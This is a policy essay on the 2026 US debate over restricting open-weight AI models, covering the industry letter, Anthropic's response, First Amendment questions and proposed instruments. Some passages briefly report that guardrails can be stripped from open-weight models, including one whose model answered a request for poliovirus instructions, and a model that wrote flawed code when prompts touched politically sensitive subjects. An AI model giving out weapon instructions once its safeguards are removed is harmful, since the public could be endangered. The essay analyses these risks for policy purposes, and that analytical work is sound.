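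## The arguments for and against restricting open weights

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 32 technology companies and industry groups urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces their letter in full. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

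### The parties and what they sell

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more companies run their own. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers to run models on, and smaller signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in hosting open-weight models.

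OpenAI and Google are more surprising signatories, because cheap open-weight models compete with the closed models they sell. But both companies also publish smaller open-weight models, and signing the letter did not commit them to anything. The letter opposes "premature restrictions", so they could still support later ones. Remler points out that the signatories never mention China, although Chinese companies publish most of the models that the US government was considering restricting.

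Anthropic was the only leading developer of closed models that declined to sign. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and asked for tighter chip controls on China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

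All three measures would burden Anthropic's competitors. Chinese developers would lose chips and training data, and open-weight developers would have to pay for tests that Anthropic already runs. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, even though a ban would have protected Anthropic's American sales more directly than any of the three measures.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, joined the argument later. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported its appeal to Congress. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*. Many software companies build products on both open-weight and closed models, so they benefit from low prices and a wide choice. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*, BSA (2026) asks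 governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", meaning that the law should judge how an organisation uses a model, not how the developer made it available. However, in a July letter to a Senate committee, BSA (2026) supported some rules for developers, namely narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security.

Most advocates of stricter limits work at universities and think tanks. Mark MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, Remler used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, and Özcan and colleagues work at a Brussels think tank. With no models to sell, they have less to gain commercially than the companies do, but they also don't bear the losses from an unnecessary restriction.

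### The case for restricting the most capable models

The case rests on five premises:

1. The most capable models can help people do grave harm.
2. Safeguards in an open-weight model do not last.
3. Publication is final.
4. Attackers gain more from the weights than defenders do.
5. A rule would bind the people who matter.

The argument for an outright restriction depends on all five premises. If someone considered each premise 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That could still justify a restriction if the harm were a pandemic. But an opponent only has to refute one premise, and a milder measure, such as compulsory testing, requires little more than a serious possibility that the first premise is true.

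The claim that open-weight models can cause grave harm is well supported for hacking but uncertain for biology, where the harm could be much greater. Attackers have used these models to break into banks and ministries, while the evidence on biology comes from experiments. Brookings objects that people who want to restrict Chinese models usually cite threats to national security with little or no evidence. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence could be a costly mistake. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone, but MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked.

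Hardly anyone disputes that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The signatories of the industry letter rightly answer that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", but the owner of a closed model can repair it for every user at once. A better objection is that developers may learn to leave dangerous abilities out of the weights by filtering training data or using separate modules. Amodei accepts that this may be possible and thinks testing should settle whether it works. If it does, a rule against all highly capable open-weight models would block some safe ones.

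The signatories also concede that a developer cannot withdraw published weights. For many users, this is an advantage. When the Commerce Department's export order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, customers lost access for nearly three weeks, which could not have happened to a company with its own copy. Opponents of restrictions can also argue that old models matter less over time, because attackers move to newer ones and defenders fix the flaws that the old ones could find. This argument is fairly convincing for software but much less so for biology, since a working recipe for a pathogen would stay dangerous until there was a vaccine or treatment.

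Amodei and the signatories disagree most sharply about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. His best-case example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

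Both sides could be right about different threats. A software company knows its own code better than an intruder does and can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release. Such tests mostly measure what a model can do, not how quickly a hospital installs a fix or a factory makes a vaccine, so governments would have to study defences separately.

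The last premise, that a rule would bind the people likely to misuse the models, is probably the weakest. Amodei himself argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because the people he worries about probably don't run legitimate American businesses. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though criminals break those laws. A ban that covered download sites and cloud companies would push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary users would rarely go.

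This reply works poorly for small models, which friends can share and run on a laptop. MacCarthy also admits that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and looks to cooperation with China to close that gap. The two governments already work together against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse images. Limiting dangerous models would require much more of the Chinese government, because China's leading companies publish them.

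### The case for openness

Open weights have several independent benefits. They could lower prices, for example, even if they did little for research. Opponents of restrictions also argue that domestic limits are futile, which, if correct, would be a reason to reject a restriction even if the benefits of open weights were small.

Competition is the most visible benefit of open weights. Anyone with servers can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a start-up founder who cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing, and an AI assistant company, Lindy, that replaced Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are anecdotes, but the growth of open-weight traffic also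 suggests that users are switching to open models.

Some critics fear that free models will discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to a critic who calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, and argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. So far, attracting investment seems to be harder for open-weight developers than for closed ones. According to Hedlin, some open-weight developers have trouble raising money because investors doubt that free weights will earn enough. Anthropic, whose models are closed, became the world's most valuable start-up in a year when cheap alternatives were easy to find.

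The competition argument is weaker against a rule that covers only the most capable models. The signatories recommend using efficient, specialised models for most work and saving "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". If most businesses can do that, a narrow rule would let them keep most of the savings. They would lose more over time if the rule's threshold stayed fixed while ordinary software came to need stronger models.

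Control over data is a more durable benefit. A company that runs a model itself does not have to send confidential files to a provider, and no provider can raise the price or withdraw the version the company relies on. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* extends the argument to activists who oppose authoritarian governments. These activists have more reason than most people to avoid a service that keeps records.

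Remler objects that keeping data in-house does not make the model trustworthy. CAISI found Chinese models unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Remler also cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. These are good reasons to test a model or choose another, but they are not arguments against open weights in general. An American or European open-weight model would give a company the same control over its data.

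Advocates of restriction can propose that independent researchers study the most capable models in a secure environment without receiving a copy of the weights. This would preserve some independent research, but someone would have to decide who gets access, and the screening could become a bottleneck, as it did with OPT-175B. Researchers can also use weaker public models for many studies of how models work. However, findings on weak models do not always hold for strong ones, so a complete restriction on the most capable models would limit what outsiders could learn about the models that matter most.

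Closed models can also substitute for open weights in defence, since their owners can give vetted security teams a version with fewer refusals. Project Glasswing did this for selected organisations. But a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer may never be selected, and an organisation under attack cannot wait for approval. BSA wants governments to pay for shared defensive resources, such as tools for testing models and reference datasets. These would help small organisations whether or not the law restricted open weights.

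Another argument against restriction is that it would be futile. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on whatever they can download. If the strongest models available for download are Chinese, an American limit changes who supplies the models more than it changes what attackers can get.

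The argument that restricting open weights is futile is strong when foreign models are as good as the one the rule would withhold, and weaker when the American model is ahead. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and an open-weight model with similar hacking results, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download in early November. Publishing Mythos 5's weights at launch would have given attackers that ability about five months sooner. Whether that delay justifies a restriction depends on what defenders do with the time. The futility argument also has little force against a rule that applies to every model offered in the United States, wherever its developer is based.

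### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Any American rule that required permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that block speech or publication in advance. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would look very much like a prior restraint.

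The closest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. Export rules required him to ask the State Department, which refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech, according to an essay in Lawfare. The essay nevertheless argues that publishing weights generally isn't protected, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody can learn what a developer meant to say by reading a file of a trillion numbers.

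Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. On that view, a court should apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic would surely count as a compelling interest, but it would be harder to prove that a given model made one more likely and that no milder measure would be enough.

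Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers are not really messages from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT can give an opinion on the best Beatle that everyone at OpenAI would reject. The article does not claim that weights and outputs have no protection at all. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. The two positions may be compatible because a release usually also includes code and technical papers, which have a much stronger claim to protection than the weights.

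*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) distinguishes between what a thing does and what it expresses. A weights file does both to some degree, so courts might well treat it differently depending on what the government wants to control. A rule aimed at a model's ability to write exploits would be easier to defend than one aimed at the political opinions in its output. Remler's proposed standards for Chinese models include ideological alignment, and that part would be the most vulnerable in court if the government used it to stop Americans from publishing or using a model.

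Because the answer is uncertain, Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licensing system is sensible. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get prompt review by a court. For weights, Congress could let a developer publish unless an agency objected within a fixed period and persuaded a judge that the danger was real. The agency then couldn't block a release by delaying. Other measures, such as buying models or controlling chip exports, raise fewer problems because they don't require the government to decide what anyone may publish.

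### The proposed instruments

The proposals differ most in when they apply. Those that apply before publication can keep a model's weights private, while later ones can only make the weights harder to get or use.

| Instrument | When it acts | What it could prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain open weights | Before publication for domestic developers, afterwards for foreign models | A dangerous domestic release; open business use of a foreign model | Foreign developers publish anyway and criminals keep their copies |
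| Tiered release tied to tests | Between private testing and public weights | Publication before anyone has studied the risks | Developers choose lenient tests or skip a stage |
| Mandatory testing of all capable models | Before any release, hosted or open | Releases with unmeasured dangers | Tests miss an ability, or a bad result has no consequence |
| Safe harbour | Before scheduled open releases | Dependence on Chinese models | Developers refuse the bargain or publish weak models |
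| Chip controls | During training | Some stronger foreign models, or their early arrival | Smuggling, rented foreign computers and more efficient training |
| Hosting controls | After publication | Easy access to models too large to run at home | Private copies, foreign hosts and small models |
| Public purchase of safer models | Before training, through a promise of payment | A shortage of safe alternatives | Attackers go on using less safe models |

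Although a ban would be the simplest restriction to announce, it would be the hardest to enforce. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models with the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, since customs officers can stop a car at a port but not a model downloaded over the internet. A related proposal is to control exports of American open-weight models. According to another essay in Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home.

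Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release instead. A developer would widen access only as it gathered evidence that the risks were manageable, and the most capable models might never reach the last tier. They note that developers have no common standard for deciding when to widen access, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A shared standard would reduce that problem only if an outside body decided when a model had met it. Otherwise, tiered release would differ little from what developers do now.

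Mandatory testing has the widest support. Amodei wants it, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities. MacCarthy wants to include open weights in a compulsory federal programme. BSA's support for narrow safeguards is compatible with mandatory testing, and the signatories of the industry letter praise rigorous evaluation but do not ask the government to require it. The main disagreement is about what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy would outlaw the model, because a review without that power would be ineffective. Amodei's statement does not name a consequence. If a law left this unclear, an open-weight model could be released for download despite worrying test results.

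A testing programme would also need staff and a willingness to publish its results. Remler, who was at the State Department at the time, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations, a tiny fraction of the cost of training the models. The standards could begin as voluntary guidance and become binding through contracts, as happened with the government's rules for protecting sensitive information held by defence suppliers. The standards would then influence companies that sell to the government well before Congress passed a law.

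Leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour that would grant this protection to developers that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Only the safe harbour and public purchase would aim to increase the number of open releases. A schedule lets businesses plan, but it also creates pressure to pass a model that is due. Evaluators would need the power to postpone a release without the developer losing its protection, or both evaluators and developers would have a reason to overlook bad results.

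Chip controls mainly address a different danger. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than the United States has and use it for war or repression. That could happen whether or not the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. He argues that China cannot overtake America without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) counters that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs, and that DeepSeek built very competitive models despite the controls. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The controls therefore probably delay Chinese models without stopping them, and the delay shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

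For models already published, Remler would use the Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology in American communications networks. In 2024 the department used them to ban the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a single Russian company, and in January 2025 to restrict a whole category, Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Either approach could stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models. Remler wants test results published first, because a ban without evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. Remler also considers the administration's idea of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models meaningless unless customers can see how the models did in tests.

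Hedlin would rather give people a better model to download. Under an advance market commitment, the government would set standards for performance and safety and promise a fixed payment, due only on delivery, to any American developer that met them. It would take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the sum would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. The standards could require a worst-case fine-tuning test, which would make careful testing profitable. A safe American model could reduce ordinary companies' dependence on Chinese models, but it would not remove dangerous models from the internet, and someone planning an attack would still choose the least restricted one. Hedlin also argues that it would help diplomacy, because a US proposal for joint limits on open weights would be more credible if the limits also applied to strong American models.

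### How release choices change the debate

How a developer stages a release affects which of these arguments people have time to make. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it launched the model, so nobody had time to argue for a delay. Moonshot first launched K3 as a hosted model, so people had time to argue about restricting it before its weights were available. The industry letter came out eight days after the hosted launch. By then, talk of a ban had revived and the two institutes had published their hacking tests.

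The companies made better use of the time than officials did, because they already had trade groups, lobbyists and many customers who wanted cheap models, while officials had to agree on a measure before they could defend it. MacCarthy thinks open weights were excluded from the White House's voluntary review partly because of a successful campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He thinks the campaign went too far, because it opposed a ban on Chinese models but ended up sparing American ones from review as well. The administration had favoured open models since 2025, so the campaign may have strengthened a decision that was already likely.

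The date of publication also changes which side has the better argument. While K3 was only hosted, a critic could still ask Moonshot to wait. After the weights were released on 27 July, anyone who wanted a restriction had to explain how it would reach copies that people already held. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put the developers on its export blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had changed its service on its own to make its models' reasoning harder to extract, which could slow the training of future Chinese models but did not affect K3.

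Moonshot had announced its publication date at launch, so both sides were arguing under a deadline that neither controlled. In November, Z.ai instead tied publication of GLM-5.4's weights to the completion of its safety work. Such a condition lets critics ask what the work consists of and who will check it, and lets supporters show that it is sufficient. Z.ai would have made both easier by publishing the tests that GLM-5.4 had to pass.
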